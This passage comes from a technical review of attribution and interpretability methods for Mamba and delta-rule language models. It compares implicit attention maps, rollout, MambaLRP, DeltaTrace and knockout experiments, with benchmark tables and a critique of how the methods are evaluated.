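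| Activation | COMET | Alignment error rate | Error, layers 0–16 | Layers 16–32 | Layers 32–48 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.3 | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SiLU, original model | 83.4 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| SiLU, with extra pretraining | 83.6 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| ReLU | 82.8 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.07 |

Without an activation, the split is exact and translation quality hardly changes. It drops by 0.3 points compared with the SiLU model that had the same extra pretraining, which is the fairest comparison.

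The errors of the original model are difficult to judge because the paper doesn't divide them by the size of the outputs. An average difference of 0.57 is negligible if a typical coordinate is 50 but severe if it is 0.5. Pitorro and Treviso call the error minimal because the alignment error rate barely changes, but word alignment may be too coarse to reveal it. Alignment depends only on which source word scores highest, and that can stay the same even when the contributions are far off.

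The exact version also explains a different model from the original. It suits a developer choosing an architecture, but the frozen factor is better for someone who wants to know why an existing model gave a particular answer.

### Where retrieval fails

The retrieval experiments use LaTIM to examine models' mistakes. Four pretrained Mamba-2 models read a text that assigns numbers to made-up names, and have to return the number for one of them. With one name in a text of 1,024 tokens, all four models were right at least 99 per cent of the time. With more names, accuracy depended strongly on whether the question was about the first one.

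| Names in the text | Question about | 130M | 370M | 780M | 1.4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | First name | 74.3% | 65.4% | 76.9% | 81.7% |
| Two | Second name | 41.2% | 47.3% | 59.1% | 43.6% |
| Four | First name | 46.9% | 53.6% | 82.0% | 64.4% |
| Four | A later name | 22.2% | 26.7% | 53.4% | 31.8% |

In one example, the 370-million-parameter model should have returned the number for "itchy-obligation" but gave the number for "determined-consignment", which came earlier. LaTIM's map highlighted both numbers, while implicit attention highlighted words such as "determined" and "mentioned". *LaTIM* presents this as a sign that its map is more accurate, and reports that the first name consistently receives more weight.

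The accuracy figures are good evidence of a bias towards the first name, and they do not depend on a map. The heatmap adds a plausible picture of one failure. A reader would expect a good explanation to highlight the two numbers, but the experiment did not test whether the model relied on those tokens rather than on the words that implicit attention picked out.

A second task asks for the three most frequent words in a long string of coded words. One word occurred 68 times, and its first few occurrences had much higher scores than the rest. Pitorro and Treviso describe this as decaying attention and suggest that it may explain why Mamba counts badly. The decay in the recurrence can't cause this pattern, because it shrinks the oldest writes most and would favour the latest occurrences. The layer may instead write less strongly when a word repeats, or its queries may match the early occurrences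 better. The paper doesn't report the step sizes and the query-key products separately, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

### Other architectures

Pitorro and Treviso say that LaTIM can also handle DeltaNet and mLSTM, a matrix-state layer from the xLSTM family, but they test neither. They say that applying LaTIM to a new architecture requires a matrix for the recurrence and a way to handle the block's nonlinear steps.

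For delta-rule layers, the backward sweep already supplies the matrix. The nonlinear steps resemble Mamba's. In the Gated DeltaNet-2 block that Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe, a short convolution and a SiLU act on the queries, keys and values, and the output passes through an RMS normalisation, a gate and a projection. LaTIM's approximation would therefore cause the same kind of error here, and the frozen factor would again avoid it. The gate is easier to interpret than Mamba-2's because this block normalises before the gate, whereas Mamba-2 normalises after it and can undo a small gate value.

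Using contribution vectors still requires a choice between a value map and a correction map. In the earlier two-token example, the output is (6.56, −2.4). The value map gives the first token a contribution of (−1.44, −2.4) and an ALTI score of 0.16, while the correction map gives it a contribution of zero.

Softmax layers also need some adaptation: *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* extends ALTI-Logit to the Llama models, which required new ways to handle RMS normalisation and heads that share keys and values. With both kinds of layer covered, contribution vectors would have a clear advantage over weights in hybrid models. A softmax weight of 0.4 is not comparable to a Gated DeltaNet weight of 0.4, but both layers add their outputs to the same residual vector, so the lengths of their contributions are in the same units.

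Such scores are also needed in practice. Vision-language models save computation by discarding unimportant image tokens, which requires an estimate of each token's importance. *V-CoLA* (2026) describes this compression as largely unexplored for models with linear attention and argues that the estimates must account for the architecture.

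## From layer maps to an explanation of a prediction

To decide which tokens a model can discard, we need to know how much each input token affects the final output. A map of one layer does not show this. Earlier layers have already mixed the tokens, so a large weight in the column for "trophy" may pass on information that came from other tokens. Later layers may not use what this layer wrote. The map is also the same whichever class or word we want to explain. An attribution scores each input token by its support for a given prediction, so it has to cover all the layers and be specific to one output.

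### Multiplying the maps of all layers

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced for transformers in 2020, combines the maps of all layers by matrix multiplication. Ali and colleagues adapted it to Mamba. They average the core matrices of all channels in a layer, add the identity matrix $I$ to represent the skip connection, and multiply the results:

$$\rho = \big(I+\bar\alpha^{(\Lambda)}\big)\cdots\big(I+\bar\alpha^{(2)}\big)\big(I+\bar\alpha^{(1)}\big).$$

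Here $\bar\alpha^{(\lambda)}$ is the averaged matrix of layer $\lambda$, and $\Lambda$ is the number of layers. Each row of $\rho$ contains the scores of the input tokens for one final position. For an image classifier, Ali and colleagues take the row of the classification token, arrange its scores in a grid that matches the image patches, and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. Vision Mamba reads the patches in both directions, so they first add the maps of the two directions.

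Softmax weights are positive, so every extra path between two tokens raises their rollout score. With signed weights, paths can cancel. Suppose that token 1 has a weight of 0.5 in token 2's row in the first layer and −0.5 in the second:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{layer 2}}\ \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{layer 1}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

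Rollout then gives token 1 a score of zero for token 2. This is correct if the layers have only one channel, because the second layer removes exactly what the first one added. But the same averages can arise with two channels, A and B, if the first layer has a weight of 1 in A and 0 in B, and the second has 0 in A and −1 in B. Token 1 then changes both coordinates of token 2's vector, but its score is still zero. Taking absolute values before multiplying gives a score of 1 in both cases, which is wrong in the one-channel case because token 1's contributions cancel.

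The arbitrary scale of Mamba-1's weights also affects rollout. Rescaling a layer's weights by a factor of two leaves the identity matrix unchanged, so the layer counts for twice as much in the product.

### Adding the gradient of a class

Rollout gives the same heatmap for every class. To explain a particular class, Ali and colleagues use Mamba-Attribution, which brings in the gradient of the class score. A gradient measures how fast the score rises when some number inside the model rises. For each layer, the method computes

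$$\beta^{(\lambda)} = I + \big(\bar g^{(\lambda)} \odot \bar\alpha^{(\lambda)}\big)^+,$$

where $\bar g^{(\lambda)}$ is the gradient with respect to the block's output, averaged over channels, and $(\cdot)^+$ sets negative entries to zero. It then multiplies the layers as rollout does. With no negative entries left, paths can't cancel, but tokens that counted against the class vanish from the result.

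The formula adapts Transformer-Attribution, which uses the gradient with respect to each attention weight. That gradient includes the value vector, because the effect of raising a weight depends on what it multiplies. Mamba-Attribution instead uses the gradient with respect to the block's output, which does not include the earlier token's input. If the gradient is 2, the weight is −1 and the input is −2, the token raises the class score, since 2 × −1 × −2 = 4. But gradient times weight is −2, so Mamba-Attribution sets the entry to zero.

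Averaging gradients and weights across channels before multiplying them loses more information than multiplying first. If two channels have gradients of 1 and −1 and weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the product is 0.5 in each channel, yet both averages are zero. The gradient also has one number per token, while the map has one per pair of tokens, and it is unclear from the formula whether to apply the gradient to rows or columns. Rows make more sense because the gradient belongs to the receiving token. I would therefore treat Mamba-Attribution as a heuristic and judge it by its test results.

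### Removing pixels and words

A perturbation test masks parts of the input in the order of their scores. Ali and colleagues masked between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels of ImageNet photographs and measured the area under the model's accuracy curve. A low area is good when the pixels scored most relevant are masked first, since accuracy should fall early, and a high area is good when the least relevant are masked first, since accuracy should hold up. Zimerman and colleagues repeated the tests with the whole-block matrix. In the table, "average" means the plain average of the maps, and mIoU again measures agreement with hand-drawn object outlines.

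| Map | Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | mIoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mamba, core matrix | Average | 17.27 | 34.03 | 45.09 |
| | Rollout | 18.81 | 41.86 | 51.51 |
| | Attribution | 16.62 | 39.63 | 54.24 |
| Mamba, whole block | Average | 13.26 | 47.71 | 47.28 |
| | Rollout | 12.83 | 50.04 | 58.48 |
| | Attribution | 11.35 | 51.31 | 62.51 |
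| Vision transformer | Average | 20.69 | 40.77 | 36.94 |
| | Rollout | 20.59 | 43.53 | 47.85 |
| | Attribution | 15.35 | 48.09 | 60.63 |

In the perturbation tests, the choice of matrix mattered more than the choice of method. A plain average of whole-block matrices did better than the best result from the core matrix, whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first. With the core matrix, the more elaborate method did not consistently help, since attribution scored below rollout when the least relevant pixels were removed first.

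Small differences in mIoU probably mean little. The core matrix scores 54.24 here but 53.19 in the ablation of the block's parts, even though the two calculations appear to be nearly the same.

The tests in the table compare explanation methods on the same model. Ali and colleagues warned against using them to rank models by explainability, so the results do not show that Mamba is easier to explain than a transformer. A model that starts with higher accuracy, or loses less accuracy when patches are blacked out, has a larger area in both directions whatever the explanation. With the core matrix, Mamba usually had the smaller area in both directions, and Ali and colleagues suggested that it might be more sensitive to blacked-out patches. They proposed blurring the patches instead.

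That can't be the main reason for the core matrix's 39.63, because the whole-block matrix later reached 51.31 on the same kind of model. Subtracting one area from the other removes some of the dependence on the model, and gives a gap of 23.0 points for attribution with the core matrix, 40.0 with the whole-block matrix and 32.7 for the transformer. I trust the improvement from 23.0 to 40.0, but draw no conclusion from the whole-block matrix's lead over the transformer.

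The whole-block matrix also improved the language results, but the gains were smaller. Zimerman and colleagues tested pretrained Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of exam questions. In the activation test, which adds the most relevant words first, the matrix raised the score from 0.915 to 0.934 for one model and from 0.918 to 0.939 for the other. In the pruning test, which removes the least relevant words first and measures the squared change in the output, it reduced the error from 1.765 to 1.588 and from 1.239 to 1.082.

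According to that table's caption, lower is better for activation and higher is better for pruning, which would make the whole-block matrix worse in all four comparisons. The caption is almost certainly wrong, because it contradicts the arrow in the header and the values in bold. It also contradicts the logic of the tests, since adding the right words should restore the prediction quickly and removing irrelevant ones should change it little.

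Zimerman and colleagues also applied the matrices to AMPLIFY, a prompting technique that takes explanations from a smaller proxy model and adds them to the worked examples in a prompt. Across two Mamba models and three reasoning tasks, AMPLIFY with the whole-block matrix raised accuracy by about 6 points on average over the ordinary prompt. Most of that gain came from AMPLIFY itself, since the whole-block matrix beat the core matrix by only 1.2 points on average and was very slightly worse on one task.

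All of these results date from 2024 and come from small models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. None of the models uses the delta rule.

### What masking does to the gates

Perturbation tests have a particular weakness on gated recurrent models, because masking a token removes its content and also changes the gates that the layer computes from it. In a Mamba block, the convolution carries the change to the next three tokens, so their gates, keys and queries change too.

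The token that only erases in the earlier example has a weight of zero, so a test that removes the least relevant tokens first would start with it. If the masked token no longer changes the state, the output rises from 0.1 to 10.

The map correctly describes the sum with the gates frozen, but it fails the test because the test measures a token's total effect, including its effect on the gates. Conversely, an inaccurate map may score well because it happens to highlight tokens that control the gates. A good score is therefore evidence that a ranking is useful, but it doesn't show that the individual weights are right.

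### Passing relevance backwards

We can also explain a prediction without computing any maps. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the inputs of the last operation, then divides each share among the inputs of the operation before, until it reaches the tokens. These shares are called relevance. Under LRP's conservation rule, no step may create or lose relevance, so the token scores should sum to the output. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) worked out how to satisfy this rule in Mamba-1.

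They begin with the simplest form of LRP, which multiplies each input by its gradient. For a linear function without a constant term, these products sum exactly to the output. Three parts of a Mamba block break the rule:

- The SiLU activation. For an input of 2 it returns 1.76, but input times gradient is 2.18. MambaLRP treats the sigmoid factor as a constant, which brings the product back to 1.76.
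- The recurrence. Its decays, keys and queries depend on the input, so the gradient contains extra terms for changes in them. MambaLRP treats all of them as constants.
- The output gate. It multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so the gradient method counts their product twice. If the quantities are 3 and 2, the output is 6 but the relevance is 12. MambaLRP passes half of the output's relevance to each factor.

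In code, the repairs are a few calls that stop gradients at chosen points, followed by an ordinary backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also use existing rules for normalisation and convolution layers. The token scores then nearly sum to the output. The gap comes from biases, which are not attributed to any token.

MambaLRP modifies the backward pass through the activation and the recurrence by treating their coefficients as constants, which is the same step that produces an implicit attention matrix. If it also treated the output gate as constant, the backward pass would give the same result as multiplying the complete maps of every channel through every layer, with the projections between them. Rollout approximates that product with one averaged map per layer. A backward pass doesn't need to build the maps, and it doesn't average channels before they interact.

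MambaLRP handles the output gate differently from the whole-block matrix. The matrix treats the gate as constant, while MambaLRP sends half of the relevance through it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the options by removing parts of the input and tracking the predicted class's score. They took the area under the score curve when the least relevant parts are removed first and subtracted the area when the most relevant are removed first, so a higher value is better.

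| Version | Film reviews (Mamba-130M) | ImageNet (Vision Mamba) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MambaLRP | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Activation not repaired | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Output gate not repaired | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Output gate frozen | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Recurrence not repaired | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Freezing the gate did worse than splitting the relevance, which is direct evidence against one of the choices behind the whole-block matrix, at least for ranking the parts of an input. More surprisingly, freezing also did worse than leaving the double counting in place, even though freezing obeys the conservation rule and double counting breaks it. Conservation therefore can't be the whole reason MambaLRP works. Letting some relevance flow through the gate seems to matter more.

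In the last row, gradients flow through the decays, keys and queries, and the explanation becomes almost useless on ImageNet. These factors may still be important, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while masking a token can change a decay by a large amount. The gradient may therefore be the wrong way to measure their effect.

MambaLRP scored higher than the other methods in every comparison. The table gives results for ImageNet and for a task of inferring a person's medical occupation from a short biography.

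| Method | Biographies, Mamba-130M | Biographies, Mamba-2.8B | ImageNet, Vision Mamba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.044 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Input times gradient | 0.200 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.296 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| Rollout | 2.228 | 2.241 | 2.427 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 3.126 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| LRP without the Mamba repairs | 2.217 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 3.906 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

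Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

Three features of the comparison make the lead over the map-based methods less decisive. First, Rollout and Mamba-Attribution used the core matrix, but in tests by Zimerman and colleagues, the whole-block matrix widened the gap between the two masking orders from 23.0 to 40.0 points. Second, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had to write their own versions of both methods for the language models because no code was available. Third, the measure favours signed scores. A signed method can rank the parts that oppose the prediction last, and removing them first may even raise the class score. Mamba-Attribution sets the scores of those parts to zero, so it can't tell them from irrelevant parts.

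MambaLRP is faster, though. On Mamba-130M it took 0.43 seconds per text, compared with 2.67 for Mamba-Attribution and 22.8 for Integrated Gradients. Mamba's fast kernels cut MambaLRP's time to 0.03 seconds. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues give no times for the map-based methods with these kernels, presumably because the kernels never produce the map.

### Reading the relevance scores

An explanation can be useful even when the model's answer is right. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hid a passkey, 6300, in a long text that also contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300". A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters produced the correct number, but MambaLRP assigned much of the relevance to the room number. If these scores are accurate, the model gave the right answer for the wrong reason, which a test of accuracy would not reveal. Changing the room number and seeing whether the answer changes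 would check this. Without that check, the scores only suggest that the model relied on the room number.

The scores can also reach further back than any single map. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had Mamba-130M continue 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens and recorded the ten most relevant tokens for each new word. Most were among the last few tokens, but some were thousands of tokens back. Ye and colleagues, however, found that even the far-reaching channels in one layer of a model of this size did not reach further on longer texts. Both can be true because information can cross a long text in several steps, one layer at a time. The distant tokens may also have made the top ten with very small scores.

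### Maps from gradients

Some recurrent layers, such as the LSTM, have no implicit attention matrix. We can still build a gradient-based interaction map for them, which is a table with the same shape as an attention matrix that shows how strongly each output token responds to a small change in each input token. The map uses the full derivative, so it includes each input token's effect on the gates.

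Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From Sparsity to Simplicity*, used such maps to study image transformers whose attention layers they had replaced with Mamba or LSTM modules. The maps show sensitivities for both replacements, but for the original transformer they plotted attention scores, which are weights in a sum. Differences between the transformer's panel and the others can therefore come from the change of measure as well as the change of architecture. Using a gradient-based map for the transformer too would remove the difference in measure.

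### Dividing a measured difference

DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues' method, includes the gates without using gradients. It compares two runs of the model. In the original run, the model reads the full prompt. In the reference run, an end-of-sequence token replaces each prompt token that the researcher wants to explain. The model scores the same stored response in both runs, and the score $F$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The difference $\Delta F$ measures how much masking the prompt tokens lowers the score, and DeltaTrace divides this difference among the masked tokens.

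The division works backwards through the model with secant slopes. A gradient is the slope of a curve at one point, while a secant slope is the slope of the straight line between two points. Suppose that the input to a SiLU is −1 in the reference run and 2 in the original run, so that its output rises from −0.27 to 1.76. The secant slope is 2.03 / 3 = 0.68. Multiplied by the change in the input, it gives exactly the change in the output. The gradient at 2 is 1.09 and would predict a change of 3.27. (If the reference input is 0, the secant slope is 0.88, the same as the frozen factor in an implicit attention matrix.)

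Products need a further choice, because both factors can change at once. DeltaTrace multiplies each factor's change by the other factor's average over the two runs:

$$\Delta(ab) = \bar a\,\Delta b + \bar b\,\Delta a.$$

In a softmax layer, this rule splits the change in the output between the change in the weights and the change in the values. Another rule handles the softmax itself, where raising the weight on one token lowers the weights on the others. At the bottom of the model, DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each coordinate of a token's embedding by that coordinate's slope, then adds the products to get the token's score. The token scores sum to $\Delta F$, apart from rounding. Tokens with positive scores supported the response, and those with negative scores counted against it.

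A Gated DeltaNet layer multiplies many changing quantities in sequence, from the decay of the old state to the final readout. DeltaTrace carries slopes backwards from each readout to the state, and from each state to the one before, so an early token gets a share of the attribution if what it wrote persists through many updates. It assigns slopes to values, keys, queries, decays and write strengths.

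For each product in this chain, we can combine the first factor's original value with the second's reference value, or the first's reference value with the second's original value. DeltaTrace runs the layer's whole backward calculation with one pairing, repeats it with the other, and averages the slopes.

For the erasing token, the state in the original run is 10 and the decay is 0.01, so the layer outputs 0.1. If the state in the reference run is 0 and the decay is 1, the layer outputs 0.

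| Method | Token 1 (writes 10) | Token 2 (erases) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen coefficients, as in the map and MambaLRP | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| DeltaTrace's rule, one assignment | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| DeltaTrace's rule, reversed assignment | 10 | −9.9 | 0.1 |
| DeltaTrace's rule, average | 5.05 | −4.95 | 0.1 |
| Masking each token separately | 0.1 | −9.9 | −9.8 |

The erasing token now gets a negative score, which is an improvement over the value map and the correction map, since neither has a cell for erasure by decay. But the table also shows that the scores depend heavily on the convention used to divide the change. Both assignments account for the full change, yet their scores for the first token differ by a factor of 100. The average is a reasonable compromise, but nothing in the model makes it the correct choice, and a long recurrence allows many more ways of dividing the change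 than the two that DeltaTrace averages.

The stored response also affects the scores, because the model computes the probability of a late word from the earlier part of the response as well as the prompt. If the reasoning has already repeated a name from the prompt, later words may depend on the repetition, and masking the name in the prompt then lowers their probability less. The scores therefore explain the probability of a fixed text, and the model might have generated a quite different response if given the masked prompt.

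### How well DeltaTrace ranks tokens

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B and compared it with FlashTrace, a 2026 method that treats a stretch of the response as a unit and traces its sources back in repeated steps. FlashTrace does not give signed scores that sum to the change in the response.

They used two deletion measures. One of them, RISE, replaces the highest-ranked tokens with end-of-sequence tokens in 20 steps and scores the same response after each step. It rescales the scores so the full prompt gives 1 and the fully masked prompt gives 0, then takes the area under the curve. A good ranking makes the curve fall early, so a lower area is better.

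Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also takes into account the sizes of the scores. At each step it adds a penalty equal to the gap between the remaining response score and the remaining share of positive attribution. If the deleted tokens held 80 per cent of the attribution but the response score fell by only 30 per cent, 0.2 of the attribution and 0.7 of the response score remain, so the penalty is 0.5. A lower MAS is again better.

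The last two columns give recall, the percentage of the annotated evidence that appears among the top-ranked tokens. For HotpotQA, recall is the percentage of questions for which the ranking found every supporting sentence.

| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | MAS, FlashTrace | MAS, DeltaTrace | Recall, FlashTrace | Recall, DeltaTrace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up 2 keys | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.255 | 0.131 | 52.9 | 71.9 |
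| Look up 4 keys | 0.141 | 0.158 | 0.265 | 0.224 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Look up 8 keys | 0.370 | 0.403 | 0.439 | 0.589 | 10.7 | 14.6 |
| Find 2 values of one key | 0.097 | 0.080 | 0.247 | 0.108 | 60.5 | 83.5 |
| Find 4 values of one key | 0.128 | 0.113 | 0.254 | 0.151 | 46.2 | 61.4 |
| Find 8 values of one key | 0.251 | 0.221 | 0.326 | 0.299 | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| Track a variable, 2 hops | 0.151 | 0.110 | 0.222 | 0.130 | 67.8 | 94.2 |
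| Track a variable, 4 hops | 0.116 | 0.101 | 0.189 | 0.134 | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| Track a variable, 6 hops | 0.130 | 0.115 | 0.205 | 0.150 | 83.1 | 97.4 |
| Track a variable, 10 hops | 0.154 | 0.156 | 0.231 | 0.204 | 81.9 | 94.2 |
| HotpotQA | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.313 | 0.237 | 58.3 | 95.8 |
| MATH | 0.378 | 0.264 | 0.484 | 0.337 | – | – |
| MoreHopQA | 0.209 | 0.143 | 0.289 | 0.200 | – | – |

DeltaTrace has the lower RISE on 9 of the 13 tasks and the lower MAS on 12. Its RISE improves most on mathematics and on questions that combine several facts, the tasks closest to ordinary use. Two of its four losses in RISE, on the tasks with 2 keys and 10 hops, are tiny.

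The losses follow a pattern, however. DeltaTrace has the higher RISE on all three tasks that ask for several keys, and these are also its only losses in RISE on Qwen3-8B, a pure transformer on which Liang and colleagues compared it with six other methods. On these tasks it finds more of the annotated evidence than FlashTrace, yet deleting its top-ranked tokens hurts the response less. The response evidently also depends on tokens outside the sentences that a person marks as evidence, so high recall doesn't guarantee a faithful ranking.

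The evaluation also somewhat favors DeltaTrace. DeltaTrace divides the effect of replacing tokens with end-of-sequence tokens, and the deletion test makes the same replacement. MAS rewards scores proportional to the change in the response, which DeltaTrace's scores are designed to be. A test that deleted the tokens or replaced them with other words would be more independent.

### Cost, signs and the question each method answers

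| Method | What the scores describe | Main computation | Signed scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout | Paths from each token to one final position, for any class | Maps of all layers | Possible, but the published heatmaps show only non-negative values |
| Mamba-Attribution | Support for one class | Maps of all layers and one backward pass | No |
| MambaLRP | Parts of the output score, with the recurrence's gates frozen | One forward and one backward pass | Yes |
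| Gradient-based map | Response of each output token to a small change in each input token | At least one backward pass per output token | Before taking absolute values |
| DeltaTrace | Parts of the change between the original and the masked prompt | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Yes |

For long texts, the methods differ more in memory use than in the number of passes. The memory needed for maps grows with the square of the text's length. MambaLRP stores the whole model's activations, so its memory use grows linearly with length, and recomputing some activations during the backward pass reduces it. DeltaTrace recomputes one layer at a time, so its extra memory also grows linearly, although the arithmetic in the softmax layers is still quadratic. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds and used 18.8 GB of peak memory, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 GB for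 FlashTrace with a single tracing step.

MambaLRP suits questions about how the existing output divides among the tokens, while DeltaTrace is better for asking what the prompt changed. Applying MambaLRP to a delta-rule layer by freezing the decays, keys, queries and write strengths would trace relevance through the value map, so a token that only erased stored content would again score zero. It isn't clear which method would rank tokens better on the same gated model, because MambaLRP has been tested only on Mamba-1 and Vision Mamba, and Liang and colleagues' comparison on the hybrid model includes only FlashTrace.

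## Testing a map by intervening on the model

Cutting a connection inside the model tests a map more precisely than masking words in the input, because masking changes every gate, key and query that the model computes from those words. If a map shows that the last token takes information from "trophy", removing that connection should change the prediction, while removing a connection with a negligible weight should not.

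The layer's output is a sum, so setting $M_{ij}$ to zero changes it by exactly $-M_{ij}x_j$, and there is no need to test this. The effect on later layers and on the final prediction is unknown and must be measured by experiment.

### Knockout with and without a softmax

Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout for transformers in 2023. The method stops one token from receiving information from another by setting the raw score for that pair to minus infinity. The softmax turns this into a weight of zero and scales up the other weights so that the row still sums to one. If we mask the first token in a row of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the row becomes 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The output therefore changes both because it loses the first value and because the other two count double. If the masked token is an attention sink with a weight of 0.9, the other weights grow tenfold.

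Setting one weight to zero in a recurrent layer without a denominator leaves the other weights unchanged. In the example row (0.45, 1.8, −1) with inputs 10, 1 and 2, setting the first weight to zero changes the output from 4.3 to −0.2.

However, the recurrence could not have produced the new row, because the cut breaks the fixed ratio between the first two tokens' weights in that row only. The researcher therefore has to build the map explicitly or subtract the unwanted term from the output, and later layers may receive vectors unlike any in training. In a delta-rule layer, cutting an entry of the value map is a different intervention from cutting the same entry of the correction map, and none of the studies below tried either.

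### Routes that stay open

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tried to block a single token in Mamba-2.8B by subtracting its term from the recurrence's output. The model could often still use that token when it copied text or recalled facts.

They attribute this to the convolution, which also feeds a token's input into the recurrence at the next three positions. In the earlier example with a filter that adds half of the previous input, the first token's total weight was 1.35, of which only 0.45 came from its own cell in the core matrix. Cutting that cell leaves 0.9, or two thirds of the total. Information can therefore pass between two tokens even when their cell in the core map is empty.

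Sharma and colleagues considered subtracting the leaked terms too, but found them hard to calculate because of the activation after the convolution. The whole-block matrix would make this possible, since it freezes the activation's factor and collects all four positions in one cell. Subtracting $H_{ij}x_j$ instead of $M_{ij}x_j$ would then remove the leaked terms as well.

Cutting the direct link from one token to another in a single layer would not block every route between them. The blocked token's step size has already faded the contributions of earlier tokens, and the convolution has already carried its influence into the keys, queries and step sizes of its neighbours. Information can also pass from the blocked token to one in between, and from there to the receiving token in a later layer. For this reason, knockout studies usually cut the same link in a window of adjacent layers.

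### Factual recall

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) set entries of the implicit attention matrix to zero and measured the probability of the correct answer. They used 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all the models in their main comparison completed correctly. In each run they cut the links from one group of tokens to the last token, across nine consecutive layers and all channels or heads at once.

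| Links to the last token from | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The subject ("Beats Music") | Drop in the late-middle layers | Drop in the late-middle layers | Drop in the late-middle layers |
| The relation ("is owned by") | Large drop in early layers, then less | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise |
| The first token | Clear drop | Little effect | Little effect |
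| The last token itself | Little effect | Sharp rise in the last layers | Little effect |

The result in the first row held for every model size tested, and for Falcon-Mamba, Llama 3 and Mistral. It supports the implicit map as a description of where information flows, since cutting the entries between the subject and the last token in a particular range of layers damages the answer. The drop appeared even though the convolution was left intact.

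In the third row, GPT-2 depends on the first token and Mamba does not, as one would expect if attention sinks come from softmax normalisation. But the comparison is not exact. If the GPT-2 knockout masks scores before the softmax, it also increases the weights on the other tokens, which may cause some of the damage.

Endy and colleagues don't explain the odd rise in Mamba-1. When they cut the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. The cut may simply make the model more confident in its first choice, which would always look like an improvement here because the test contains only facts the model already gets right. Repeating the cut with facts the model gets wrong would settle this.

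A further experiment divided the channels into thirds by their learned decay. Cutting the subject's links only in the slowest-fading third had almost the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fastest-fading third did almost nothing. This agrees with the map, but the test is weak because fast-fading channels already have weights near zero at that distance.

These interventions do not validate individual cells of a map. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, a nine-layer window covers 13,824 weights for each pair of tokens, and narrower windows had smaller effects. Endy and colleagues also did not check whether links with larger weights caused larger drops, which readers of a heatmap assume.

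Sharma and colleagues used a blunter intervention, replacing a token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, in a window of ten layers. This stops the token from sending anything specific to any later position, including through the convolution. On 700 facts, blocking the subject reduced recall in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48 of 64. The second range is about 70 per cent of the way through the model, roughly where Endy and colleagues found their drop. Agreement between two such different interventions makes it more credible that the subject's information moves to the end of the sentence around those layers.

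The two studies seem to disagree about the relation. Sharma and colleagues found that blocking the tokens outside the subject in early-middle layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 50 per cent, while Endy and colleagues found little dependence on those tokens in the same layers of Mamba. The results probably differ because Sharma and colleagues blocked all information flowing from those tokens, including between them, while Endy and colleagues cut only the direct links to the last token. Information from the relation words may well be combined before it reaches the last token.

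Sharma and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies an internal vector from one run into another. They ran the model on "Michael Jordan professionally played" and on the same prompt with Pelé, then copied vectors from the first run into the second and measured how far the answer moved back to basketball. Over 400 facts, patching the recurrence's outputs had a strong effect only at the last token, in late layers. This indicates that the last token's row in those layers is worth drawing, although it does not test the map itself.

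### Names stored one position late

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, found a case where the convolution determines which column of the core map matters. They gave a 370-million-parameter Mamba short stories to complete. In one, three friends called Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the next sentence stops just before naming the person to whom Lauren and Isaac give a necklace. The right answer is "Lucas", the only friend whose name has not been repeated. The model completes about 96 per cent of these stories correctly.

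To find the layers that move the names between positions, researchers first replaced the input to every layer's convolution with activations from a prompt containing a different name. They then restored the layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90 per cent. They always restored layer 39 of 48 first. Layers 39 and 15 appeared in every set they found, while layer 0 was missing from 82 per cent of the sets.

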